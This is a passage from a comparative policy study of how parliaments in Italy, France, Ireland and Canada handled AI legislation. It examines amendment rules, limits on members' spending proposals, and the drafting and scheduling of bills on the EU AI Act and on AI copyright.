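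Other senators had less than a day, until 10am on 12 March, to propose changes to the first 13. They submitted 18. Lorenzo Basso, a Democrat, asked why the rapporteurs had not supported a single amendment to the article on the courts. The chair replied that the rapporteurs had proposed a replacement for the whole article and presumably preferred their own wording.

Senators outside the majority had more success when they accepted the rapporteurs' wording. Under this practice, called reformulation, a rapporteur promises to support an amendment if its sponsor agrees to a new text. Basso accepted three reformulations on 11 March, and Silvia Fregolent of Italia Viva, a small centrist opposition party, accepted one.

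The most important of these amendments changed the bill's general principles. Basso and Fregolent tabled it in identical versions, and the committees adopted it. It added transparency and human oversight to the principles, along with a sentence stating that the law creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. The opposition gained two widely shared principles, but the added sentence limited what the rest of the law could require of AI companies.

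Another reformulation changed the rule on personal data. The government's text let users object to improper processing, and Basso's revised amendment replaced this with a right to object to authorised processing. This was probably an improvement, because people most need a right to object when the processing is otherwise allowed. The third reformulation updated a legal cross-reference in the provisions on disability.

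Basso and Fregolent refused the wording they were offered on another article, after the rapporteurs had said they would oppose the original amendments if the two refused it.

### The definition of an AI system

The senators corrected a technical fault in the bill's definitions. The government's definition of an AI *system* closely followed the AI Act, describing an automated system that works with varying degrees of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

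The problem was the definition of an AI *model*, the trained component on which a system is built. The government's text defined AI models as models that find patterns in data, can perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many applications. The last two criteria correspond to what the AI Act calls a *general-purpose* AI model. A model trained only to detect tumours in scans would therefore not have counted as an AI model.

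The Constitutional Affairs Committee pointed out the mismatch on 2 July 2024. The European Commission raised it on 5 November in its opinion on the draft, which Italy had to notify under EU rules on technical regulations. The Commission advised Italy to refer to the AI Act's definitions without repeating them. The Senate's committee on EU policy made a similar suggestion about two weeks later and warned that different definitions could cause conflicts between Italian and European law. The EU Court of Justice has ruled that member states may not copy an EU regulation into national law in a way that hides its European origin.

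On 11 March 2025 the rapporteurs proposed replacing both definitions with references to the AI Act, and a senator from Forza Italia, another governing party, signed an amendment with the same effect. The next day the rapporteurs added that the AI Act's definitions would also apply to any term the Italian law left undefined. The committees adopted these changes, which are now in Article 2.

The result is consistent with EU law, but Article 2 still awkwardly uses the label "AI models" for what the AI Act calls general-purpose models, so a narrow model like the tumour detector remains outside the definition. The practical effect is limited because a product that uses the model can still be an AI system. The committees also made the intended meaning clearer by adding "for general purposes" after "models" in several of the law's principles.

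The fault took eight months to correct, although the remedy was simple. The government had introduced the bill one day before the EU gave the AI Act its final approval, which may explain the outdated references elsewhere in the text. The timing does not explain the label, because the European Parliament had approved the definition of a general-purpose model in March 2024. The budget rule did not prevent the correction, since a reference to another law costs nothing.

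### A law without new money

Under Article 27 of Law 132, carrying out the law must not create new or greater costs for the public finances. Public bodies must do the work with the staff, equipment and money they already have. The only exception is a trial of AI in the foreign ministry's services, which receives €300,000 a year for 2025 and 2026.

The law authorises up to €1 billion of investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, but the money comes from an existing public venture capital fund. Spending from a fund that parliament has already approved does not count as a new cost.

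Because of this clause, the government could create many new functions in a bill that was supposed to cost almost nothing. Before clearing the bill in July 2024, the Budget Committee collected the government's assurances article by article. Officials would train in AI through existing courses. The health service would check the reliability of its AI systems during its normal inspections. The observatory on AI at work would have unpaid members. The communications regulator could enforce new rules on AI-generated content because it had recently gained 23 posts, although these were for supervising digital services.

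Some of these assurances are plausible, such as the government's argument that building accessibility into software from the start may cost little extra. But ruling out extra spending also limits how well the work can be done. The supervisor can make unannounced inspections, but Article 27 requires it to find the inspectors among its present staff. Senators tried to give the observatory a budget, but could not do so under Article 81.

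### The decrees

Much of the law depends on legislative decrees, which the government writes and which have the force of an act of parliament. The constitution allows parliament to delegate this power only for a limited time and on defined subjects, and parliament must set guiding principles. These limits are tighter than those on many British delegated powers.

Law 132 delegates three subjects to the government. The first is adapting Italian law to the AI Act, including the powers of the supervisory authorities and the penalties they can impose. The second is unlawful uses of AI. The decrees on this subject may create an offence of failing to adopt safety measures where this endangers lives or state security, and must cover civil liability and the use of AI in criminal investigations. The third, in Article 16, is the use of data, algorithms and mathematical methods to train AI.

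In November 2024 the Senate's Justice Committee suggested taking the provisions on unlawful uses out of the bill so that it could examine them properly itself. The rapporteurs kept them but narrowed the instructions, for example by dropping a general invitation to create further offences. On 19 March 2025 the committee also warned about the instructions on penalties, because the Constitutional Court's case law requires parliament to specify the type and maximum level of any criminal punishment when it delegates the power to create one.

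Members of parliament cannot amend a draft decree. The government sends it to the relevant committees for a non-binding opinion. Senate committees normally have 20 days to respond. The Senate's President can extend this once by up to ten days, or set a longer period for a complex text. Members have more influence here than they have over British regulations, because a committee can recommend specific changes before the text is final. But a proposal that Article 81 kept out of the bill is no more likely to succeed at this stage, because Article 27's ban on new costs still applies.

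The committee on EU policy had asked for a three-month deadline for the decrees on the AI Act, so that Italy could set up its supervision by the EU's date of 2 August 2025. The government's bill gave 12 months, and parliament kept that period. The law came into force on 10 October 2025, after the EU date, which gave the government until 10 October 2026. Italian law allows about three more months if the committees' time for giving opinions runs into the last weeks before the deadline. A power lapses if the government does not use it in time, and ministers then need a new act of parliament to get it back.

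## France: Article 40 and the AI bills of 2026

Article 40 of the French constitution restricts members' spending proposals more tightly than Italy's Article 81 does. Two bills from 2026 show how this affects AI law. Senators wrote the first, which would make it easier for authors to sue AI companies. Article 40 did not stop it, because it required no new public spending, but the National Assembly twice ran out of time to debate it. The second was a government bill adapting French law to EU rules. Ministers had planned to use it to name the French authorities that would enforce the EU's AI Act, but left those clauses out.

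### What Article 40 bars

Article 40 covers bills and amendments from members of both chambers, but not those from the government. A member's proposal is inadmissible if adopting it would reduce public revenue, or create or increase a public charge (a cost to the state or another public body).

Finance committee officials explain in the Assemblée nationale's *Les irrecevabilités* (2026) that a member can make up for lost revenue by raising another tax by the same amount, in a clause called a *gage* (pledge), but cannot make up for a charge. The Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution, ruled on 23 August 1985 that the ban on charges applies even if the member cuts other spending or raises revenue to pay for the charge.

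A deputy (a member of the Assembly) who wants to help small AI companies pay for licences to use French books can propose a tax credit. The credit would reduce revenue, but the amendment is admissible if the deputy offsets the loss with a gage, traditionally an extra tax on tobacco. A grant of the same value is a charge, which is inadmissible even with a gage. Article 40 therefore favours tax breaks over grants that would cost the state just as much. It also rules out a deputy's proposal for a new AI inspectorate, however the deputy would fund it.

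The officials can judge a proposal's cost against either existing law or the text under debate, which is meant to give deputies more room. They give the example of a bill that pays €100 to everyone who attends a hackathon. An amendment cutting the payment to €50 would create a cost compared with existing law, but it is admissible because it would save money compared with the bill. Similarly, if a government bill gives a regulator a new AI task, members can propose a different version that costs no more. If the bill leaves the task out, members have only existing law to rely on, and adding the task is likely to count as a new charge.

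### Who decides

The Assembly can check an amendment at three points. The chair of the committee examining a bill rules on amendments tabled there. The Assembly's President rules on those tabled for the full chamber, normally on the advice of the finance committee's chair. That chair can also rule during the debate if the government or a deputy objects to a text. Only an opposition deputy can hold the post, so ministers do not control the decision, although finance officials deal with ministers' advisers, among others. In the Senate, the finance committee checks amendments tabled for the full chamber.

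The officials have little time because deputies can table amendments until the third working day before a debate. At an Assembly hackathon on 3 and 4 July 2026, the officials described the volume of amendments as very large and growing, and asked participants how AI might help.

The officials mainly wanted a tool to find earlier amendments identical or very similar to a new one, whether in the same bill, in bills on related subjects or in the whole database. This would save time and make rulings more consistent. They warned that the tool would have to show when the basis for comparison had changed, since a ruling made against one text may be wrong against another. They also wanted software to pick out words that suggest spending, such as "grant", "support" and "contract", and to propose a ruling with a reason. A person would still have to check every amendment, so they expected these proposals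 to be of little use in obvious cases.

When officials do bar an amendment, the public record contains little about it. In May 2026 Pantel, Rossi and colleagues tried to change another bill with *Amendement CD40*. The Assembly's entry gives their names, the article they wanted to amend, the ruling ("Irrecevable 40") and the ground ("Charge"), but leaves the text blank. This is the opposite of the Italian practice, which gives the text but not the reason.

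### A presumption that costs the state nothing

The senators' bill deals with the secrecy about training data that Baroness Kidron tried to end in the UK. Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and Pierre Ouzoulias, from three political groups, sponsored it as a private member's bill.

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The bill's supporters argued that neither rule lets an author find out what happened to a particular book or song. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026) reports a few licensing agreements with the press, such as OpenAI's with Le Monde, and almost none in other cultural sectors. Talks that the culture and economy ministries began in June 2025 had failed.

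The bill's single article, quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), would change the burden of proof in civil cases. An author would need only one indication, from the system's development, deployment or output, that made it plausible that the provider had used the work. The court would then presume that the provider had used it, unless the provider proved otherwise. A chatbot repeating pages of a novel would probably be enough. Béatrice Piron, a deputy who supported the bill, said a provider could defend itself simply by keeping a register of its training data.

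Article 40 does not block this, because the bill changes what two private parties must prove to each other, gives no public body a new task and pays nobody. Courts might hear more cases, and one opponent warned that the low threshold would overload them. But French practice generally treats extra work for an existing service as an ordinary running cost, not a new charge, much as British procedure does.

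The President of the Senate also asked the Council of State for its opinion. The Council found no constitutional or EU-law obstacle, suggested some changes, and accepted that a single indication could be enough to trigger the presumption, because the provider can rebut it. The Senate adopted the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026.

### Sixteen amendments in committee

The Assembly's culture committee examined the bill on 2 June. Its rapporteur, Emmanuel Maurel, from the left-wing GDR group, wanted the Senate's text passed unchanged so that the bill would become law without going back to the Senate.

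The committee's minutes, published by the Assemblée nationale, show that it dealt with 15 amendments. Twelve came from Éric Bothorel and three from Prisca Thevenot, both members of EPR, the group of President Macron's party. The committee rejected 14, and Bothorel withdrew the other. The minutes don't list any as barred.

The amendments are numbered AC1 to AC16, but AC5, by Véronique Ludmann, is missing. *Amendement n°AC5* (Ludmann, 2026) proposed a right to information for authors whose style an AI system imitated closely enough to confuse the public. They could have asked the provider how it had used their works in training, and a refusal or 60 days of silence would have triggered the presumption. The minutes do not record why the committee never reached the amendment, although Ludmann was at the meeting. Article 40 is probably not the reason, because the amendment would have required only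 companies to act. She may have withdrawn it beforehand.

The main dispute was over how much evidence should trigger the presumption. Thevenot wanted to require "serious and concordant" indications instead of one. Maurel replied that this would make authors prove exactly what the bill was meant to help them establish. Jean Bodart, whose group supported the bill, objected more narrowly that a model can pick up an author's style indirectly, for example from other people's imitations, so a passage in that style does not prove that the model trained on the author's books. The committee could have addressed this by specifying that similar style alone is not sufficient evidence. But Maurel was refusing every change for the sake of speed, including one on the bill's scope that Bothorel said the French telecoms federation had proposed.

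Maurel had a better answer on scope. Bothorel wanted the presumption to cover only providers of AI models, not providers of systems built on them. Maurel said the Council of State had asked for systems to be included, to match the AI Act's definitions. Limiting the bill to models would also have let companies avoid responsibility by passing it along the supply chain.

*Amendement n°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted any provider that complied with the AI Act's transparency duties. This would have removed most of the bill's effect, because those duties require only a summary, and the bill's supporters wanted the presumption because a summary does not list every work.

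### Contradictory amendments on how models work

Deputies then tabled more amendments for the full chamber. Two of them, both from EPR members, show how hard it is to write a technically accurate rule about training data.

Thevenot and Genetet (2026), in *Amendement n° 40*, defined "use" as copying or communicating a work in the training corpus, and excluded any output that did not identifiably reproduce it. They explained that a model produces results by statistical inference and does not reproduce its source data. Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement n° 24*, proposed replacing the presumption with a statement that memorisation in language models may count as reproduction. He based this on a Munich court's ruling against OpenAI, which was not yet final.

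The two explanations conflict. Models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them almost word for word, so Thevenot and Genetet's general statement was wrong. Their definition still allowed for cases of identifiable copying, and it would also have settled Bodart's point about style. A debate could have shown this, but the Assembly did not reach either amendment in June.

### Two days that ran out

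The constitution gives the government priority over the agenda in two weeks out of every four. Ministers did not schedule the senators' bill in that time, so it depended on the days reserved for opposition and minority groups. A reserved day ends at a fixed time, and any bill the chamber has not reached by then has to wait for another slot.

GDR put the bill on the agenda for its day, 11 June 2026. By 9 June deputies had tabled more than a hundred amendments to the one-article bill, according to Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*. The chamber never reached it. Burnod also reported that LaScam, a society that collects royalties for authors, accused Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister from EPR's party, of organising the bill's abandonment, and the culture minister of endorsing it. LaScam had an obvious interest in the bill, and its accusation does not show what the minister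 did, but it is consistent with the EPR amendments.

The Socialist group then placed the bill on its own day, 19 November. Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, noted that technology companies warned that some AI models might leave France if it passed, without naming any. Two days before the debate, the bill slipped to seventh place on the agenda, according to Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur*. On 18 November the culture committee adopted a compromise amendment intended to let the debate go ahead. The amendment meant giving up Maurel's plan, because any change would send the bill back to the Senate. It also gave opponents a new text to amend. Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, reported that the National Rally, the far-right party that had opposed the bill in June, tabled a series of sub-amendments. The Socialists' day ended before deputies could vote on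 the bill.

The government could keep the bill from becoming law in 2026 without Article 40 or a vote, by leaving it out of the weeks when it set the agenda. Two parties that used amendments to slow the bill share the responsibility, as do the Socialists, who gave priority to six other items on a day when they set the agenda. The lost vote may have mattered, and opponents who expected to lose it had good reason to prevent it. In the June committee meeting, speakers for seven of the ten groups that took part supported the bill, while EPR, the National Rally and most of the Horizons group, another ally of the President, did not.

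### The AI Act's missing authorities

The AI Act required each member state to name its enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025. In September 2025 the economy ministry published a plan that relied on 17 existing bodies. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, a legal commentary from early 2026, the data protection authority (CNIL) would deal with 15 uses of AI, the consumer protection directorate with 14, and the broadcasting and online regulator (Arcom) with seven, often jointly with other bodies. Two state agencies would supply technical experts to all 17, partly because the authorities might have trouble recruiting their own.

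The plan needed Parliament's approval. The government intended to include it in a bill adapting French law to many EU rules, but *EU AI Act Implementation* reports that the government submitted the bill without the clauses naming the authorities. The press attributed the omission to the deadlines for other EU laws. More than five months after the deadline for designating authorities, France still had none.

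The bill that reached the Senate had 70 articles, on subjects from mortgages to fishing. Article 24 dealt with the AI Act, and other articles did name authorities for other EU rules. The Senate's account of Article 35, for example, lists Arcom and CNIL as the authorities for the EU regulation on political advertising. The bill's form therefore did not prevent ministers from naming the AI authorities in it.

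Members would have found it difficult to put the clauses back. Two rules applied:

- Article 40 would probably have barred any amendment giving a regulator new enforcement work, since the bill no longer contained that work for officials to use as a comparison. A member could have argued that the AI Act itself imposed the cost, but would have had to persuade the people checking amendments.
- Article 45 of the constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link with the bill. An amendment on AI authorities should have passed this test because of Article 24.

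Unlike Article 40, Article 45 binds the government, and the Constitutional Council can strike out unrelated clauses after a bill has passed. In the Senate, the committee in charge of a bill applies Article 45. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques* (Duplomb, Gremillet and Housseau, 2026) includes a section on how the committee would apply it to this bill.

The committee adopted 135 amendments, most of them to improve the drafting. That figure excludes any amendments that Articles 40 and 45 barred. The adopted amendments are evidence that senators could correct a technical government text in detail, at least where they were not adding to its cost.

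The full chamber had much less time. The government had chosen the accelerated procedure, under which each chamber normally reads a bill once before a joint committee tries to settle their differences. The Senate opened the debate on 17 February 2026 and adopted the bill the next day, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* (2026). Ministers can also change the timetable easily. In the same sitting, the government withdrew by letter a treaty bill due the next day, after a group leader had asked for an ordinary debate on it. The Sénat (2026) recorded the withdrawal without a vote.

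### Private duties and public oversight

If Article 40 shapes what members propose, AI proposals in France would tend to place duties on companies or ask ministers for reports rather than create public oversight. The proposals on the culture bill fit that pattern.

| Proposal | Who would have had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senators' bill: presumption of use | AI providers, in court | Adopted by the Senate, not reached in the Assembly |
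| Ludmann's right to information | AI providers, within 60 days | Never called in committee |
| Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement n° AC12*: report on data mining | The government, within nine months | Rejected in committee |
| Midy (2026), in *Amendement n° 52*: report on small AI companies | The government, within six months | Not reached in June |

Paul Midy also tabled requests for reports on the economic harm from unauthorised use and on the risk that developers would exclude French works from their training data. The committee voted on Bothorel's request, which confirms that Article 40 does not block requests for reports. British rules also allow such requests.

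During the debate, Bothorel said that lawmakers could have followed the EU's Digital Services Act and relied on transparency and access to algorithms. This form of public oversight would need officials able to examine the algorithms, and a deputy who proposed giving a French regulator the staff for it would face Article 40's limits on new spending.

For enforcement, the French sponsors relied on courts and on authors willing to sue, whereas British and Italian members unsuccessfully proposed giving that role to public bodies.

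Article 40 may not be the reason the bill relies on a rule of evidence. Copyright is a private right that owners normally enforce in court, so such a rule was a natural choice. The AI Act also leaves the supervision of general-purpose models mainly to the European Commission, which limits what a French regulator could add. One copyright bill is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

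A bill on the AI Act's authorities would be a better test, because public enforcement would be its main subject. When ministers introduce one, members will be able to propose changes to the work of the 17 bodies, but those changes cannot cost more than the government's version.

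## Ireland: the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026

In July 2026 Ireland passed the kind of law that French ministers had put off. It creates a national AI office and gives Irish regulators the powers they need to enforce the EU's AI Act. Since the law is mainly about public enforcement, many ways of strengthening it would cost public money, and only a minister may propose an amendment that could add such costs. The bill also went through parliament quickly, and the President signed it 32 days after the government published the text on 19 June.

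### The money message

The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, has an elected lower house, the Dáil, and an upper house, the Seanad. Under Article 17.2 of the constitution, no Dáil vote or law may appropriate public money unless the government has recommended the purpose to the Dáil. The Taoiseach, the prime minister, signs this recommendation, which is known as a money message. It works much like a British money resolution, except that the Dáil doesn't vote on it.

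Under the Dáil's standing orders, only a member of the government can introduce a bill whose main purpose is to spend money. If a bill's spending is incidental, any TD (member of the Dáil) can introduce it and the Dáil can approve its principle, but the committee stage cannot begin until the message arrives.

A government without a majority can therefore block a bill that it lacks the votes to defeat. In February 2018 the Dáil approved the principle of a bill from Bríd Smith, an opposition TD, to end new licences for oil and gas exploration. The minority government opposed the bill and in July 2019 declined to send a money message, so it never reached committee stage. A later government ended new licences through its own climate law in 2021.

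Under a separate standing order, only a minister can move an amendment that could impose or increase a charge on the revenue, and the chair disallows any such amendment from another member. This rule is stricter than the British one because it applies even when the government has already sent a message for the bill. Opposition TDs often ask for a ministerial report instead.

### From outline to law

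Irish ministers usually publish an outline of a bill, called a general scheme, before the full text so that a committee can hold hearings on it. Lynch and Davis (2026) describe the early stages in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a parliamentary library guide for members. McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* covers most of the later stages.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
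|---|---|
| 28 January | The minister sends the outline to the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment |
| 4 February | The government publishes the outline, and the committee holds its first hearing |
| 15 April to 13 May | The committee holds three more hearings |
| 19 June | The government publishes the bill, with 139 sections |
| 24 June | The Dáil debates and approves the bill's principle |
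| 30 June | The Dáil takes the committee stage and all its remaining stages |
| 1 July | The Seanad debates the bill's principle |
| 21 July | The President signs the bill |

The government took four and a half months to turn the outline into a bill, and the Dáil finished considering the bill 11 days after seeing it.

TDs had less information than usual in the first debate because the joint committee had not yet published its report on the outline or the results of its public consultation. The committee had also been examining a second outline, for a data bill that ministers intended to merge with the AI bill. The government's summer programme still listed the two as one bill, but the published AI bill left out the data provisions.

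Lynch and Davis finished their guide on 23 June, four days after the bill appeared and the day before the debate. They did not have time to compare how other EU countries organise AI supervision in the detail they had planned. That comparison would have been useful, because the structure of supervision was one of the few large questions the EU had left to Ireland. The government had chosen to share the work among existing regulators, which it named in ministerial regulations in July 2025, with a new office to coordinate them. A TD who preferred to concentrate the work in fewer bodies, as Italy had, would have had to research the alternatives alone.

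### Two hours in the Dáil

The order of business published by the Oireachtas (2026) gave the Dáil two hours on 30 June for the AI bill's committee stage and all later stages, including the final vote. That is less than a minute for each section. Two other bills, on a strategic gas reserve and on passenger numbers at Dublin Airport, had the same limit that day.

Under the Dáil's usual terms for a time limit, the chair ends the debate by putting a single question, which includes only the amendments that the minister has tabled or accepted. An opposition amendment that TDs have not reached by then falls without a vote of its own. A TD who withdraws an amendment in return for a minister's promise can normally bring it back at the next stage if the minister does nothing. But when both stages happen within the same two hours, the minister has no time to return with a new text and the TD has no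 time to correct a drafting fault, so any such changes have to wait for the Seanad.

The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) has the same ten Parts, four Schedules and 139 sections as the bill. Parliament may have changed the wording within sections, but it is unlikely to have added any substantial new provision. The section count does not show how many amendments members tabled or whether the chair disallowed any.

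Two hours may have been less inadequate than it seems, because many of the sections are standard provisions about board meetings, resignations, accounts and oral hearings, which TDs had little reason to dispute. The main opposition party, Sinn Féin, also supported the bill. But TDs could reasonably disagree about the sections on the Office's independence and resources, issues campaigners had been raising for months.

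### Which changes would have cost money

In October 2025 the government planned to put the AI Office inside the enterprise department. According to RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted an independent body with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts. By June 2026 the government had adopted part of this proposal, and the bill made the Office an independent statutory body.

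On 13 May the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), a public body, told the joint committee that the outline risked creating "insufficiently independent" and "inadequately resourced" oversight (IHREC, *Commission urges legislators to seize critical opportunity*, 2026). In the Dáil, Rose Conway-Walsh of Sinn Féin welcomed the Office but said its effectiveness would depend on its independence, staffing and funding. She also wanted its board to include expertise in subjects such as equality law and workers' rights (transcript: Videoparlament, *Rose Conway-Walsh*).

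These were requests made in hearings, speeches and campaigns, not amendments. Had a TD turned them into amendments, the rule on charges would have affected them very differently:

| Request | Made by | Could an amendment add to public spending? |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated budget | ICCL | Yes, if it guaranteed the Office more money |
| More staff or technical experts | ICCL, Conway-Walsh | Yes |
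| A commissioner | ICCL | Perhaps, depending on whether the post replaced another |
| Wider expertise on the board | Conway-Walsh | No, if the number of paid seats stayed the same |
| Greater independence | ICCL, IHREC, Conway-Walsh | Not if it only removed a minister's power |

If a TD had proposed that the Office employ at least 20 technical experts, the chair would have been right to treat the amendment as a charge. At the European Commission's rate of roughly €110,000 a person, the experts would cost about €2.2 million a year.

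Section 11 of the Act lets the minister give the Office directions, and section 9 requires the Office to have regard to government policy. Deleting either provision could have made the Office more independent at no cost, so an amendment to do so would have been hard to disallow on grounds of cost. The government could still have defeated the amendment, but if the Dáil had reached it in time, ministers would have had to defend the provision.

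There is a reasonable case for keeping staffing out of the Act. Needs change from year to year, so a fixed number could soon be too high or too low, and the government has to weigh the Office's funding against that of hospitals and schools when it prepares the budget. TDs can press for more money when they consider the annual spending estimates, and the Office's chief executive must answer to the Dáil's Public Accounts Committee. But the Act gives the Office a long list of duties without any minimum resources, and only the government can propose more.

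A TD's amendment giving the Office a new function could be out of order because the work might need more staff. Under section 10, however, the minister can add functions connected with the Office's existing ones by order, after consulting the Office and the ministers concerned, including the one responsible for public expenditure.

### The government's defence

In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), ministers described the bill as a technical measure that did not add to companies' existing obligations under EU law. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, told the Dáil that it "neither adds to nor alters" those obligations, according to Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026).

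This is accurate for companies, because the AI Act applies directly in every member state. Lynch and Davis also stress that the bill created no duties for the companies that supply or use AI. EU law limits what a TD could usefully have proposed, because it leaves countries little room to add requirements for AI products. The argument is weaker on enforcement. Ireland had to decide how independent the Office would be, who would sit on its board, what inspectors could do and how companies could appeal. The bill has whole Parts on these questions, none of which is purely technical.

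The AI Act also allows national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. Conway-Walsh asked for stronger protection for workers, citing an estimate that AI could displace around 7 per cent of Irish jobs. A duty on private employers to consult staff before introducing an AI system would not have increased public spending, though one that also covered public employers might have. The larger obstacle was probably that ministers had limited the bill to enforcing the AI Act, so the chair could have ruled that a new employment right was not relevant to the bill.

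The other defence was the EU timetable. Conway-Walsh herself said that Ireland needed a working system by 2 August 2026, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Pinsent Masons' *Irish law for enforcing the EU AI Act set to be finalised* explains that some parts of the AI Act, including its enforcement, depend on national legislation. The EU's ban on the most harmful uses of AI had applied since February 2025, but the named regulators still lacked the full powers and penalties to enforce it.

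The August date was becoming less important while the Dáil debated the bill. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* reports that the European Parliament had approved changes postponing the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. One duty to label AI-generated content moved to December 2026, but the other transparency duties stayed at 2 August. Irish ministers could not simply rely on the delay, because the changes did not come into force until 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

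The deadline therefore explains why the government wanted the bill passed before the summer, but not why the Dáil had so little time. Ireland published its outline six months after the August 2025 deadline for authorities and penalties. Publishing the full text in May, or taking the committee stage a week later, would have allowed more scrutiny without missing the August 2026 date. Publishing the text earlier would have meant legislating before the joint committee finished its hearings, but the government went ahead without the committee's report.

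The bill passed in July, but the Act left the minister to decide by order when each part would come into operation and when the Office would be established.

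## Canada: the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022–2025

Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, and a committee of MPs was still studying it when it died in January 2025, whereas Ireland enacted its AI law within weeks of publishing the text. Fifteen months after the bill was introduced, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the committee that he would rewrite much of it, just as the committee was about to hear witnesses on the original text. The government then tabled dozens of amendments, and the committee never reached the ones on AI.

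Champagne's party, the Liberals, governed without a majority. The opposition could outvote them six to five on the industry committee, which was responsible for the bill.

### Three acts in one bill

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which contained three separate acts in 40 clauses. *Bill C-27*, a Library of Parliament guide by Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), explains that clause 2 was a complete privacy act of 130 sections, clause 37 created a tribunal for privacy cases, and clause 39 contained the whole AI act. The privacy parts revised an earlier bill that had died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, but the AI act was new.

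The act's main duties would have required those responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using such a system if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm, and could have appointed an AI and Data Commissioner to help enforce the act.

The bill defined high-impact systems as those that met criteria "established in regulations", which the government would write after Parliament had passed the act. Neither a company selling software that ranks job applicants nor the MPs voting on the bill could tell from its text whether the company would have any duties. One MP complained of circular definitions and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?", according to openparliament.ca, a website that republishes Canadian parliamentary debates.

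In November 2022 Peter Julian, a New Democrat, asked the Speaker to let MPs vote on the AI act separately. The government argued that privacy protection linked all three acts in the bill. The Speaker found only one cross-reference between the AI act and the rest, a shared definition of personal information, and agreed to hold two votes, according to openparliament.ca (2022). The three acts still went through debate and committee together.

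On 24 April 2023, MPs approved the privacy parts by 205 to 109 and the AI part by 203 to 112 (Parliament of Canada, *C-27*, 2022). They could have removed the AI act that day, but by approving it they fixed the principle and scope against which a chair would later judge amendments.

### The three grounds for barring an amendment

A Canadian committee chair can rule an amendment out of order if it contradicts the bill's principle, exceeds its scope, or infringes the Crown's financial prerogative, the Canadian name for the financial initiative. Rick Perkins, the industry committee's Conservative vice-chair, read out these grounds in June 2024 before the committee examined a competition bill (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2024).

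The financial limit on amendments comes from the royal recommendation. Section 54 of the Constitution Act, 1867 bars the House of Commons from passing a bill that spends public money on a purpose the Governor General has not recommended, and the Governor General acts on ministers' advice. Unlike a British money resolution, the recommendation comes with the bill and MPs do not vote on it. MPs cannot amend the bill to spend more than the recommendation covers or to spend money on something else.

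Canada's rules restrict private members' bills less than Britain's do. A bill that needs a royal recommendation can go through committee without one, but the Speaker will not put it to a final vote until the government supplies it. Under the Canadian rule, Afzal Khan's committee could have debated the clauses of his constituencies bill instead of meeting and adjourning for months.

Bill C-27 needed a royal recommendation from the start because it created a tribunal with paid members, but that recommendation would not have covered every change people wanted to the AI act. Some critics objected that the minister would both promote the AI industry and regulate it. An MP who proposed moving the AI commissioner into an independent office with its own staff would probably have needed a new recommendation. Others wanted the act to cover the government's own use of AI. A chair might have ruled such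 an amendment beyond the bill's scope, because the act regulated trade and left government institutions out.

The same tests apply to ministers' amendments. Brian Masse, a New Democrat on the industry committee, recalled that a chair once barred amendments an environment minister had prepared for Masse's own bill. The government's new rules for general-purpose AI might also have raised a question of scope, because the House had approved duties for high-impact systems. But the House approved those duties without knowing what "high-impact" meant, so the limits of the bill would have been hard to judge.

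A chair rules on an amendment when the committee reaches it. The committee did not reach clause 39, so the chair did not rule on any AI amendment from either side. If the chair barred any amendments to C-27 on one of the three grounds, they were amendments to the privacy act.

### Promises without a text

The committee opened its hearings on 26 September 2023 with Champagne, who announced eight changes to his bill, three on privacy and five on AI. The AI changes would define classes of high-impact system and set separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months after he introduced the bill. They would also distinguish the responsibilities of companies that develop AI from those of companies that use it, strengthen the commissioner, and bring the act closer to the EU's AI Act.

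Champagne did not bring the wording of his amendments. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he said ministers normally table the legal text when a committee goes through the clauses. He thought it would help witnesses to know in advance what he was already fixing. Masse replied that the committee had planned about 13 meetings, with four or five witnesses at each, and had asked the witnesses to submit their own amendments. He said they would now have to guess at the minister's.

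Two days later the Privacy Commissioner came to testify. As soon as he finished his opening remarks, opposition members stopped the hearing and passed a motion demanding the texts, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). On 3 October Champagne sent a letter describing the changes, again without their wording.

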